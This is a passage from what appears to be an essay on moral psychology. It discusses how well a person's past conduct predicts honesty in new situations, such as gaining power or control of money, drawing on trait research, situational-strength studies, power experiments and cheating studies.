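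Averaging over many acts improves prediction more for some traits than for others. Debbie Moskowitz recorded children's behaviour for eight weeks. For dominance, a child's combined score on four kinds of behaviour predicted a fifth kind better than any one of the four did alone. For dependency, the different kinds of behaviour were only weakly related, even after averaging. Funder reports that expressive habits, such as how loudly someone talks, are likely to be more consistent than behaviour aimed at a goal. This suggests that honesty may be harder to predict, since people usually lie or steal to get something.

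A small change to the formula shows what happens when the new situation differs from those in the record. Let *r* still be the correlation between any two of the acts already observed, and let *c* be the correlation between one of those acts and an act in the new kind of situation. The correlation between the average of the record and the new act is then

*c*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

and it can never exceed *c*/√*r*. If *c* is zero, a record of any length is useless.

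Suppose that acts in the same kind of situation correlate at .60, while acts in different kinds correlate at .23. An employer watches clerks handle small sums at the same desk to predict who will be honest with the safe. After one observation of each clerk, the correlation with honesty at the safe is .23. After nine it is .29, and further observations at the desk could not raise it above .30. If he had instead observed each clerk once in each of nine different kinds of situation, the correlation would be .41.

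The figure of .60 is only an illustration, but the pattern holds whenever people are more consistent within a kind of situation than between kinds. Repeated observations at the desk mostly measure how each clerk behaves at the desk. Nine varied tests therefore predict a clerk's conduct at the safe better than twenty years of identical days at the desk, although the long record predicts conduct at the desk much better.

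Psychologists can estimate *c* only by observing people in both kinds of situation, so nobody can estimate it for a position that no one has ever held, even with a longer record from familiar situations.

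## Stable patterns within changing behaviour

The formulas for predicting a new act from a person's record treat every departure from their average as noise. Two theories in psychology treat much of this variation as part of the person. William Fleeson describes a trait as a range of behaviour with its own centre and width. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda look for the situations in which someone regularly goes above or below their average. If either theory is right, people can behave very differently from one day to the next and still have a stable character, and an employer can learn more from a bookkeeper's record than how honest she usually is.

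### Traits as ranges of behaviour

Fleeson's 2001 paper *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* reported three studies in which people recorded their own behaviour during two to three weeks of everyday life. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* explains that participants rate, several times a day and on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect) describes what they are doing. Counting how often someone gives each rating for a trait produces a *density distribution*, which shows how her behaviour on that trait varies from moment to moment.

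The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. A person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than average behaviour varied from person to person, and it varied about as much as their emotions did. This evidence suggests that extraverts are often quiet, though less often than other people.

Yet the averages hardly moved. People's averages in one week typically correlated with their averages in another at about .9.

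Such high correlations result partly from averaging. With 35 ratings a week, weekly averages would correlate at .90 even if single ratings correlated at only .20. Situationists can therefore accept this result, as they could accept Epstein's.

Fleeson also found that the width of a person's distribution of behaviour is stable. Some people stay close to their average week after week, while others range far from it. For extraversion, the width reflected how strongly a person reacted to situational cues that invite outgoing behaviour.

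In 2009 Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined the results of a series of these studies. According to *How Stable, Really?*, they again found more variation within people than between them, and people's scores on ordinary trait questionnaires predicted their average behaviour. The scores also predicted reports from randomly chosen moments, though the wide variation in each person's behaviour limits the accuracy of these predictions.

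We can estimate that limit from more recent figures. In the daily-life part of *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, lasting differences between people accounted for 48 per cent (extraversion) to 58 per cent (agreeableness) of the variance in momentary behaviour. Someone who knew everyone's true average could therefore predict single reports with a correlation of about .69 to .76. That is much higher than the limit of .48 for the children's honesty tests, but those tests recorded what the children did. These participants rated themselves, and a person with a settled idea of herself as agreeable may give similar ratings whatever she has just done.

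In *Eavesdropping on character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues used recordings instead of self-ratings to study everyday moral behaviour, such as showing sympathy or gratitude. They had 186 people wear a recorder that picked up snippets of sound over one or two weekends, and then coded the recordings for such behaviour. People differed from one another in stable ways. This is compatible with John Doris's earlier argument that most people lack character, because people who spend their weekends with the same family and friends can behave stably without behaving consistently across different kinds of situation.

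There is some evidence that in-the-moment records of a moral trait predict a different kind of act. *Experience sampling, compassion, and eudaimonia* reports that people's compassion in daily life varied with the situation but was still fairly consistent. This compassion, together with their sense of living well, predicted whether they would donate money they had won in a laboratory task, while standard assessments did not. However, a small donation in a laboratory is an easy test of compassion.

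### What produces the spread

A density distribution describes behaviour without explaining it. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) defines a trait as both the distribution and the goals, beliefs and interpretations that produce each momentary state. Suppose a reserved man talks freely through a job interview and then sits silently on the train home. He wanted the job and believed that talking would help him get it. He remains reserved on average because he seldom has a reason to be so outgoing. In this theory, the same causes explain why a person's behaviour varies widely and why its average is stable. A person's goals respond to circumstances, but they tend to be similar from one week to the next.

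The explanation is incomplete until someone identifies the mechanisms, which Fleeson and Jayawickreme list as work still to do. If a psychologist infers the man's goal from his talkativeness, the goal cannot help predict that talkativeness, so researchers have to measure goals and beliefs before the behaviour occurs.

It is also unclear how well the theory applies to virtues. *Whole trait theory: Does it work for virtue?* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2016) argues that people have robust, global traits that strongly predict how they act, but most of the supporting evidence concerns the Big Five. For virtues that allow few lapses, such as faithfulness, the lower end of the distribution matters more than its centre.

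### Aggression at a summer camp

Density distributions show how much a person varies, but not when. To find out whether people vary in regular ways, Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp and published their main analysis in 1994. The children had emotional disturbances, according to Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*. Mischel and Shoda describe the study in detail in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995).

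Earlier researchers had usually defined situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodwork. The camp team wanted to know which features mattered to the children. In a preliminary study, they asked children and staff for everything they knew about a particular child, and noted the conditions people attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two most prominent features were whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child.

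The team used these features to choose five situations to record. Another child might tease, provoke or threaten the child, or approach him in a friendly way. An adult might praise him, warn him, or exclude him from an activity for a while. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers scored each child against the others in the same situation. A score of 1 meant he was one standard deviation more aggressive than the average child in that situation. His scores in the five situations formed a profile. The team then divided his encounters into two sets, calculated a profile from each, and correlated the two. If the ups and downs in the profiles were noise, these correlations should have averaged about zero.

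Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above the average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but slightly below average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most verbally aggressive, relative to the other children, when another child was friendly, and not especially aggressive when warned. Each child's two profiles correlated, at .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. The table gives the averages for the whole group.

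| Behaviour | Stability over all five situations | Stability over the three unpleasant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not computed | .32 |

The right-hand column shows the more impressive result for aggression and compliance. Some children were reliably more aggressive when other children teased them, and others when adults warned or punished them, so the children differed in more than whether they reacted badly to unpleasant or to pleasant encounters.

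This child shouts if an adult warns him but not if another child teases him, a pattern psychologists call an *if-then signature*. The evidence is weaker for friendly and helpful talk, which is closer to virtue than the other behaviours in the table. The study also covered only one summer in one camp, so it shows that patterns recurred among the same people in the same surroundings, but not whether they would last through a change of school or into adulthood.

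### Two people with the same average

Behavioural signatures make averages less informative than they look. Suppose an employer gives two clerks, Ruth and Martin, ten chances to tell the truth in each of four kinds of situation. The numbers show how often each is truthful.

| Situation | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| The truth would earn the clerk a reprimand | 4 | 10 |
| The truth would get a colleague into trouble | 6 | 8 |
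| A lie would please a customer | 8 | 6 |
| A lie would bring the clerk money | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 7 |

Both clerks tell the truth seven times in ten on average, so they look equally honest, but Ruth lies mostly out of fear and Martin mostly for gain. An employer who knew the situation could predict each clerk's behaviour very well. An employer who only correlated the two clerks' honesty across situations would conclude that it did not carry over from one to another. Mischel and Shoda point out that stable signatures necessarily limit cross-situational consistency, because people's ranking changes with the situation.

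They compare averages to climate and signatures to weather. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages could not forecast tomorrow's rain.

Individual patterns of behaviour across situations seem to be about as important as general traits. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes a study of Dutch and Italian students who reported how they behaved in many situations. General differences between people, general differences between situations, and individual patterns each accounted for about 12 per cent of the variance. In a second Dutch study, which also used reports from peers, individual patterns and general differences between people each accounted for about 20 per cent, and differences between situations for about 12 per cent.

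We can use the second set of figures to estimate how much knowing people's signatures would improve prediction. When everyone faces the same situation, its general effect is the same for all, so 88 per cent of the variance remains. Someone who knew only each person's average could predict behaviour with a correlation of √(20/88), or .48. Someone who also knew how each person differed from that average in this kind of situation could reach √(40/88), or .67. That is a large gain, but questionnaire answers may overstate how regular people are, and predicting this well requires having already observed them in that kind of situation.

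Signatures may also help explain why people believe in consistent character. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of conscientiousness in 63 college students, which Mischel and Peake had used to argue against aggregation. Students who saw themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near .5, compared with almost zero for students who saw themselves as inconsistent. When people call themselves consistent, they may mean that they keep to their own pattern.

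### Beliefs, goals and feelings

Mischel and Shoda explain signatures with their cognitive-affective model, which describes personality as a network of five kinds of mental element: beliefs and expectations, feelings, goals and values, ways of interpreting events, and skills and plans for controlling one's own behaviour. Features of a situation activate some of these elements, which then activate or suppress others until the person acts. The connections stay much the same across situations, but different situations activate different parts of the network.

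The same event can mean different things to different people. Suppose someone spills milk on a teenage boy in a cafeteria queue. If he thinks he is being teased, he may feel humiliated, expect more of the same, and want to retaliate. Another boy, who thinks it was an accident, reaches for a napkin.

Mischel and Shoda tested whether such a network could produce signatures by simulating 100 people in 15 situations. The simulated people differed only in the connections between their mental elements. Their profiles had an average stability of .66, although Mischel and Shoda acknowledge that this figure depends on how much randomness they built in. The simulated people also had different average levels of behaviour, even though nothing in the networks corresponded to a general disposition. A stable average therefore does not require a single trait behind it.

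The psychologist John Johnson complained in 1999 that the model merely relabels the common-sense view that people act on their beliefs, desires and abilities. The criticism is fair to much of the theory's vocabulary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, but less so to the camp study, because common sense did not establish that a child's pattern in July would resemble his pattern in August, or how closely.

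More seriously, the model can accommodate almost any behaviour. If a clerk who has always been honest about money steals from the safe, a defender can answer that the safe meant something different to her. That answer explains the theft only if someone worked out beforehand what the safe would mean to her. The camp researchers met this standard, since they chose the five situations in advance and used the same ones for every child.

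Some philosophers, including Nancy Snow, have used the model to defend Aristotle against situationism. The model allows for global traits. A person's fear of rats, for example, connects beliefs about disease with a wish to escape, and can affect what she does in the office, at the pool or in bed. A cluster of beliefs, goals and feelings about other people's suffering might work in the same way and amount to compassion. But the encyclopedia points out that the clusters could equally be narrow, and that global ones could be vices or mixtures of good and bad. Harman and Doris could accept most of the model and still deny that most people are virtuous.

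Mischel and Shoda count moods among the situations to which people respond, and mention that finding a coin can change a person's mood. Romo, who would risk his life for a stranger only when in a good mood, therefore has a stable behavioural signature, but he isn't courageous.

### Predicting conduct in an unobserved situation

A density distribution shows how likely a person is to behave in different ways. An employer who knows how a bookkeeper behaves on average and how much her behaviour varies can estimate how often she will fall below some standard, even without knowing why. The variation matters most when the employer fears a rare but serious lapse.

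Suppose two bookkeepers both average 5 on a seven-point scale of honesty, their scores follow a bell curve, and any score below 3 is a serious lapse. The first, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, will fall below 3 about once in 32,000 occasions. The second, with a standard deviation of 1, will do so about once in 44. Over 100 independent occasions, the chance of at least one serious lapse is 0.3 per cent for the first bookkeeper and 90 per cent for the second.

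These odds are least reliable for serious lapses, where they matter most. Such lapses are rare, so even a long record may contain none, and the estimate then depends on the shape assumed for the distribution. The odds also apply only if the new occasion comes from the same mix of situations as the old ones. If holding the keys to a safe shifts the whole distribution towards worse conduct, acts that used to be extremely rare may become common.

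A signature can better predict conduct in a new situation, but only if that situation resembles a familiar one in what it means to the person. The resemblance need not be obvious to anyone else. The encyclopedia's example is a man who feels criticised at both the bowling alley and the office, and defends himself the same way in each. Someone who had seen him only at the bowling alley could predict his conduct at the office if she knew he would feel criticised there.

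The shop owner choosing between Ruth and Martin for the keys to the safe faces this problem. If the safe is mainly a chance to take money, he should choose Ruth, who told the truth all ten times when a lie would have gained her something. But if she miscounts the cash one evening, admitting it would get her reprimanded, and she told the truth in only four of ten such cases. To use the table, he has to know which of these situations she will think she is in.

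Even then, the person may change. Mischel and Shoda expect the network to stay stable only if there is no new learning, development or biochemical change, and a new position can teach people things about themselves and others that alter what they expect and want. If the position also offers something that neither clerk has ever been offered, no row of the table applies to it, and the owner has only the clerks' averages to go on, which are both seven.

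## Strong situations, weak situations and the effect of power

The clerks' averages also reveal more when the clerks were freer to behave differently. If the owner counts the till every evening, a dishonest clerk will act much like an honest one. Psychologists use *situational strength* for the degree to which circumstances push everyone towards the same behaviour. *Dissecting Situational Strength* (Dalal, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) gives traffic lights as the classic example. At a red light, daring and cautious drivers both stop, so an onlooker learns almost nothing about their temperaments. A yellow light is a weaker situation because the right response is less obvious, and daring drivers tend to speed up while cautious ones brake.

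### What makes a situation strong

Walter Mischel developed the idea of situational strength in the 1970s. He considered a situation strong when everyone interprets it the same way, agrees on the proper response, has enough incentive to give it and has the necessary skills. *A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences* (Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, 2010) sorted the ways researchers had measured strength into four components.

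| Component | A situation is stronger when |
|---|---|
| Clarity | people can easily tell what they should do |
| Consistency | the instructions and expectations they face agree with one another |
| Constraints | rules, supervisors or other outside forces limit their choices |
| Consequences | their actions matter a great deal to themselves or others |

A situation can be weak even when the stakes are high. A chief executive, for example, may have few constraints but make decisions with major consequences. A strong situation can also push people towards harm, as the experimenter's orders did in Milgram's laboratory.

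The formula that Walker, Smith and Vul used for museum visitors shows how a strong situation can make differences in character harder to see in conduct. Suppose half of all clerks are honest (*d* = 1) and half are not (*d* = −1). When nobody is checking (*s* = 0), honest clerks record a cash sale correctly 73 per cent of the time and dishonest clerks 27 per cent. Under close supervision (*s* = 4), the rates are 99 and 95 per cent. The correlation between a clerk's honesty and whether she records the sale correctly falls from .46 to .13.

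A clean record under supervision is therefore weak evidence of honesty. In this example, an employer would need about 24 correct entries in a row under supervision to learn as much about a clerk as from one correct entry with nobody checking. A false entry, however, is stronger evidence of dishonesty when made under supervision. One such entry raises the chance that the clerk is dishonest to 88 per cent, compared with 73 per cent if nobody was checking.

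### Tests of the idea

For decades most psychologists treated it as obvious that strong situations dampen the effects of personality. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, traced where this claim came from, looked for evidence to support it, and reported that the evidence fell short.

In the same year, Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, on conscientiousness and job performance. According to Dalal and colleagues, the correlation was .09 in very strong occupations, such as operating subway trains or nuclear equipment, and .24 in very weak ones, such as curating or writing poetry. Guessing that the more conscientious of two workers would perform better would be right about 53% of the time in the strong occupations and 58% in the weak ones. Conscientiousness predicted performance better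 in the weak occupations, as Mischel expected, but it was only a modest guide even where people had a lot of freedom.

Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, extended the test to all the Big Five traits. They collected correlations between personality and performance from earlier studies and matched each occupation to ratings in O*NET, an American database of jobs. They separated two aspects of strength: how much freedom people had in how they worked, and how serious the results of their work were for other people.

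All five traits predicted performance better in jobs that gave people more freedom. In jobs where the work had serious consequences, the predictions were weaker only for agreeableness and openness. This suggests that constraints hide personality more reliably than high stakes do. The difference matters for positions of power, where the stakes are high and the constraints are few. Judge and Zapata's examples of people with great freedom to make decisions included judges and chief executives.

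Judge and Zapata also tested *trait activation*, the idea that a trait affects behaviour only when the situation contains cues relevant to it. Extraversion predicted performance better in jobs that required social skills, and openness did so in jobs that required new ideas. Agreeableness was less of an advantage in competitive jobs. Judge and Zapata also expected conscientiousness to predict performance better in jobs that required attention to detail, but it predicted performance less well in them. Perhaps such jobs make everyone careful, but that explanation came after the result.

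According to trait activation theory, conduct in a weak situation reveals something about a person's honesty only if the person is also tempted. A clerk alone in a shop with an empty till is in a weak situation, since nobody limits what she does, but her conduct reveals nothing about her honesty because she has nothing to steal.

Other researchers have found similar patterns for attitudes to work. Bowling, Khazon and colleagues combined 101 samples totalling 19,494 people and found, as they had predicted, that constraints weakened the link between job satisfaction and performance (*Situational Strength as a Moderator of the Relationship Between Job Satisfaction and Job Performance*). Collins, Galvin and Meyer (2019) found that identifying with an employer was more strongly related to work outcomes among people with more discretion (*Situational Strength as a Moderator of the Relationship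 Between Organizational Identification and Work Outcomes*).

Most of this evidence compares people who chose different jobs. Poets and subway drivers differ in many ways besides how closely they are supervised, and a poet's performance is harder to measure than a train's punctuality. A few studies examine misconduct, which is more relevant to character. Dalal and colleagues asked employees about the four components of situational strength in their own jobs, and found that the link between conscientiousness and behaviour that harmed the employer depended on how constrained the employees were.

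The claim is now much better supported than it was in 2009. It is still a comparison of how well traits predict conduct in strong and weak situations, and removing constraints does not make anyone's conduct easy to predict.

### The view that power reveals the person

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) defines power as the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. Someone who gains power has more choices and fewer people who can stop her. If nothing else changes, power is a weak situation and should reveal the character she already had.

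Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, compared people who attend to others' needs in their relationships with people who expect a fair return for what they give. They used *priming*, exposing people to words or surroundings that bring an idea to mind without drawing attention to it. When primed with power, people who attend to others' needs behaved more responsibly towards others, while people who expect a fair return served their own interests more. Without the power prime, the two groups behaved alike.

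In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation* (2008), Galinsky, Magee and colleagues argued that power protects people from outside influence in general. In one of their five experiments, 52 students completed word fragments, and half of them were given fragments of words related to power, such as "boss" and "authority". All the students then saw example product names and invented their own. Students who had completed the power words avoided the examples' endings in 40 per cent of their names, compared with 18 per cent for the other students. In a negotiation experiment, people with power relied more on their own cooperative or competitive leanings and less on their opponent's reputation.

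DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, which is roughly how important being a moral person is to someone's view of herself. Feeling powerful was associated with less selfish behaviour in people with a strong moral identity and more selfish behaviour in people with a weak one. They also found that power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral issues and people with a weak one less alert to them.

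If this view is right, an employer can safely give power to good people, provided he can tell who they are.

### How well experiments on priming have held up

Much of the evidence that power reveals the person depends on priming, which has a poor record. In the best-known case, people who read words about old age supposedly walked more slowly afterwards. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) counts eight articles that had reported such effects by 2012. Since then, independent preregistered studies have largely failed to replicate them, and most priming researchers have stopped working on it.

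Priming people with power could still work, but recent results are discouraging. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports three preregistered studies. One used words related to power, as Galinsky and colleagues had, and another asked people to recall a time when they had power. Neither method made people feel more powerful. A modified memory task in the third study did, but it had no effect on how much people cared about their reputations.

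These studies measured a different outcome, so they do not directly refute the earlier findings. A defender could also say that priming works without changing people's sense of their own power. But an experiment with 52 students deserves little weight when a larger effort could not get its basic method to work. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Does power corrupt the mind?* that asking participants to remember having power gives them a good idea of what the researchers are studying, so they may behave as they think powerful people are supposed to.

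The survey by DeCelles and colleagues doesn't depend on priming, but it cannot show that power caused the behaviour. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that give people real power over someone else's money.

### Paid games in which leaders could take from followers

Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and appointed 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to pay himself and his followers, who were sitting in the same room. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. He could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or he could take 50 extra points, in which case his followers lost 60 in total.

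The researchers varied power by giving leaders either one follower or three, and by giving some leaders a fourth option. This option gave the leader 150 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 180. Giurge and colleagues later ran the same game with students at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows the share of leaders who took extra points. Bendahan and colleagues' figures are estimates from their statistical model.

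| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders took more often when they had the fourth option. Having more followers increased taking only in the first experiment, perhaps partly because the loss there was divided among the followers. When a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60, but three followers lost only 20 each. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have thought they were doing less harm to each person.

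The effect of the fourth option does not show that power changed anyone's values. In the later experiment, 25 per cent of leaders with three options took the 50 points. Among leaders with four options, 29 per cent took the 50 points and 22 per cent took the 150. Nearly all of the increase came from people choosing the new and more profitable option, so many of them may have been willing to act dishonestly for 150 points but not for 50. The result was also somewhat fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had left out because their groups were too small to guarantee anonymity.

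### Whether honesty protected leaders

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed leaders as their power grew. Several weeks earlier, the students had taken a personality test that included a measure of honesty. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent said the leader should take extra points, and the researchers told everyone the result.

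The 168 leaders then each made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers. In the third, those 72 also received the option of taking 150 points. The other 96 kept the power they started with. Leaders earned $59 on average, so the stakes were fairly high for a student experiment.

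Among leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of taking extra points in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 per cent. Among the others, it stayed between 13 and 15 per cent. Some leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader should not take extra points. Of these, 81 per cent of those whose power had grown broke that standard at least once in the last two stages, as did 53 per cent of those whose power had not.

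At the start, leaders who scored one standard deviation higher on honesty took about a third of a standard deviation less. But extra power increased how much leaders took, and Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that this increase was smaller among more honest leaders. They concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from the effect of power.

If everyone's taking rose by a similar amount, the honest leaders would still have taken less than the others in the last stage, though more than they had at first, so this result does not show that honesty made no difference in the end. Honesty may also have given some protection that the experiment was too small to detect, since only 72 leaders gained power.

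Across both groups, the amount leaders took rose more over the three stages if they were more conscientious. This should worry anyone who selects leaders for being reliable. Bendahan and colleagues had not predicted the result and were reluctant to interpret it, but it resembles one from the French version of Milgram's experiment, in which conscientious people gave stronger shocks.

### The view that power changes the person

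People who think that power corrupts usually mean that it changes how the powerful see themselves and others, not only that it brings larger temptations. Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which power made people more confident, less willing to take advice and worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view, though many of these only asked participants to imagine or remember having power. Mead and colleagues (2018) suggested that power increases narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement, in people with high testosterone. But in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, extra power led leaders with low testosterone, as well as those with high testosterone, to take more.

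Giurge and colleagues tested for a change in thinking more directly. After leaders learned how much power they would have, but before they divided the money, they answered questions about moral dilemmas unrelated to the game. One dilemma was whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose to a patient in pain. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principle than leaders with one follower. The difference was about 7 points on a measure that averaged 39.

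If this result is right, even a few minutes of minor power can affect how people reason about unrelated moral questions. It is less clear that this change in reasoning affected what leaders did, because leaders with three followers reasoned differently but did not take more often, and the estimated link between reasoning and taking disappeared in some analyses.

The paid games give good evidence that more people take from others when power lets them take more, but much weaker evidence that power itself makes people worse. They also count against the more hopeful version of the view that power reveals character, in which good people become better or at least stay the same. If that version were right, honesty should have mattered more as power grew, and it did not. DeCelles and colleagues found such a pattern for moral identity, but they studied the feeling of power, and nobody seems to have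 tested moral identity in a game like Bendahan's.

### Judging someone before she has power

The shop owner has watched his bookkeeper mostly in strong situations. Her manager checks her figures, the rules are clear, and she would lose her job if she stole. When she gets the keys to the safe, several of these constraints disappear together. Her character will have more influence on what she does, but the owner has learned little about her character from watching her work under supervision.

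He could learn more from the times when she was free to cheat and had something to gain. The overpayment she reported is one example, since nobody else had noticed it. One such act may reveal more than months of accurate figures that someone else checked. But the overpayment was small, and the leaders in the paid games show that people who resist a small gain may not resist one three times as large.

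Real positions of power also differ from the games in ways that could make conduct either better or worse. The leaders in the games were anonymous and could not be punished, whereas most powerful people have a reputation to lose and someone who could remove them. But if power gradually makes people feel entitled to more, its effects might appear only after years in office, and the games were too short to detect them.

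## Narrow traits and mixed traits as accounts of ordinary character

People who lack the virtues still differ from one another in lasting ways, so they must have some kind of character. Philosophers have described this character as a bundle of narrow traits, as broad traits that mix good with bad, or as a set of ordinary vices such as cowardice. Mark Alfano adds that people behave more virtuously when others call them virtuous.

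These ideas lead to different advice about someone like Helen, who has been treasurer of a local charity for ten years. She handles a few hundred pounds a month, two trustees check her accounts, and nothing has ever gone missing. Then a supporter leaves the charity £2 million, and the trustees give Helen sole control of it.

### Doris's local traits

John Doris thinks a typical character is *fragmented*, meaning that it consists of many local traits, some good and some bad, with little connection between them. One of his examples of a local trait is courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. Webber notes that someone could have this trait and still be a coward in the same weather with new acquaintances. The same sailor might also be too frightened to see a doctor about a lump.

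Other philosophers had already accepted that virtue can vary between broad areas of life, so that an honest official may be an unfaithful husband. Doris argues in *Character and Consistency* that conflicting traits often appear even within a single area, so the same official might be scrupulous about contracts and dishonest about expenses. Peter Vranas concluded that a person who behaves admirably in many situations and deplorably in many others is not good, bad or in between.

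A fragmented character need not be chaotic. Doris argues that a fairly complete list of someone's local traits would reveal a lot about how she will behave, and that some people have a set of traits that suits the life they lead.

On this account, Helen's record shows that she is honest with small sums that other people check. Doris would not predict that she will steal from the new fund, but he would say that her record gives little reason to expect that she won't. The trustees would do better to ask how most people have behaved with sole control of a fortune.

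### How narrowly to define a trait

A review of Doris's *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that he does not specify how local a local trait is. If Henry is honest at work but not at home, his trait might be honesty at work, or only honesty in financial disclosures.

Helen might be honest in general, honest with the charity's money, or honest with small amounts of the charity's money when someone checks. All three descriptions fit every entry in her accounts, but they lead to different predictions about how she would handle the fund.

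If the description of a local trait includes every feature of a person's past situations, it predicts only what she will do when those situations recur. The list of traits also becomes too long to manage. If ten features of a situation affected honesty, and each could be present or absent, there would be 1,024 kinds of situation to observe. But a broad description such as "honest at work" covers situations in which the same person behaves differently, which is the inconsistency that led Doris to propose local traits.

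Swanson objects in *John Doris' Excellence Adventure* that local traits explain very little. Saying that Helen is honest with small, checked sums because she has the trait of honesty with small, checked sums only repeats the observation. Webber argues that the experiments support local traits only if a trait is just a link between a stimulus and a response. If a trait is an inner inclination, a person can have it in many situations but act on it in only some of them, because other inclinations compete with it.

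Researchers could work out how narrowly to define a trait by varying one feature of the situation at a time and seeing where people stop being consistent. If treasurers behaved the same with small and large sums but differently with and without checks, the trait's description should mention checks and leave out the amount. Nobody can do this for Helen from her accounts, because neither the sums nor the checks have ever varied.

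### Miller's mixed traits

The philosopher Christian Miller developed a different account in two books published in 2013 and 2014. He thinks most people have *mixed traits*, which he describes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry as global traits that are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A mixed trait combines some morally good dispositions with some bad ones.

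For example, someone who hears a crash in the next room may both want to help and dread looking foolish. She helps when she is alone, but the dread may stop her when a calm stranger is sitting beside her. She has both motives in each situation, and they would also affect her in a fire or a street accident. Miller can therefore accept that most people are inconsistent by the standard of compassion without concluding that their traits are narrow.

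Mixed traits are more useful than local ones for predicting conduct in a new situation. Someone who knew how strongly a person felt each desire could work out which ones the situation would arouse. As with Mischel and Shoda's model, this works only if someone measures the desires before the person acts.

If Miller is right, everyday judgements of character are often wrong, because most of the people we call honest or dishonest are neither. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* discusses this as a challenge to trusting such judgements, even if global traits are common.

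### Which cheating experiments still count

Miller relies heavily on experiments in which people could cheat for money. An essay published by the John Templeton Foundation describes one by Lisa Shu and colleagues, who gave participants 20 maths problems and paid them 50 cents for each correct answer. Some participants had no chance to cheat. In the usual version of this experiment, the other participants mark their own answers, shred the paper and report their score.

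Christianity Today's *How the Ten Commandments Stop Us from Cheating* (2016) reports a similar experiment with harder problems. People who could not cheat solved 3.1 on average, and people who shredded their papers claimed 4.2. The second group therefore claimed about 1.1 problems too many, when they could have claimed nearly 17 too many. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) explain such results by two competing motives. People want the money, but they also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can excuse.

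Miller calls this combination of motives a mixed trait. An honest person would not cheat even when nobody could find out, and a thoroughly dishonest one would claim all 20. *Are Most of Us Honest People?* concludes that most people qualify as neither honest nor dishonest.

But an average cannot show how many people cheated. It would be the same 1.1 extra problems if everyone exaggerated slightly, or if one person in 15 claimed to have solved all 20 and the rest were truthful. Only the first case would suggest that most people have a mixed trait.

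Some of this research has also proved unreliable. Nina Mazar and her co-authors reported that recalling the Ten Commandments stopped people from cheating, but a large replication did not find this effect. In 2021 *PNAS* retracted a paper on honesty pledges by Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman because some of its data were fabricated. Harvard University later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct, which she denies, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She also co-authored the experiment with the 50-cent problems, so Miller's argument would be safer without it.

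Better evidence comes from Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013), who asked people to roll a die in private and report the number. A report of five earned the most money and a six earned nothing. Each number should come up about one time in six, so the researchers could estimate the amount of lying from the surplus of high-paying reports. They estimated that 39 per cent of people were fully honest and about 20 per cent lied as much as they could. The rest lied but claimed less than the maximum payment.

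Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a later version by David Pascual-Ezama and co-workers, in which participants rolled a die on a website that secretly recorded the true result. Sixty per cent were not fully honest, almost the same as the earlier estimate. Some reported a number they had not rolled. Others kept rolling until they got a good number and then reported it truthfully, perhaps because this let them avoid lying outright.

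In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined data from 90 experiments of this general kind, with more than 44,000 participants. On average, people took only about a quarter of the money they could have gained by lying. So the finding that many people cheat a little does not depend on the discredited work.

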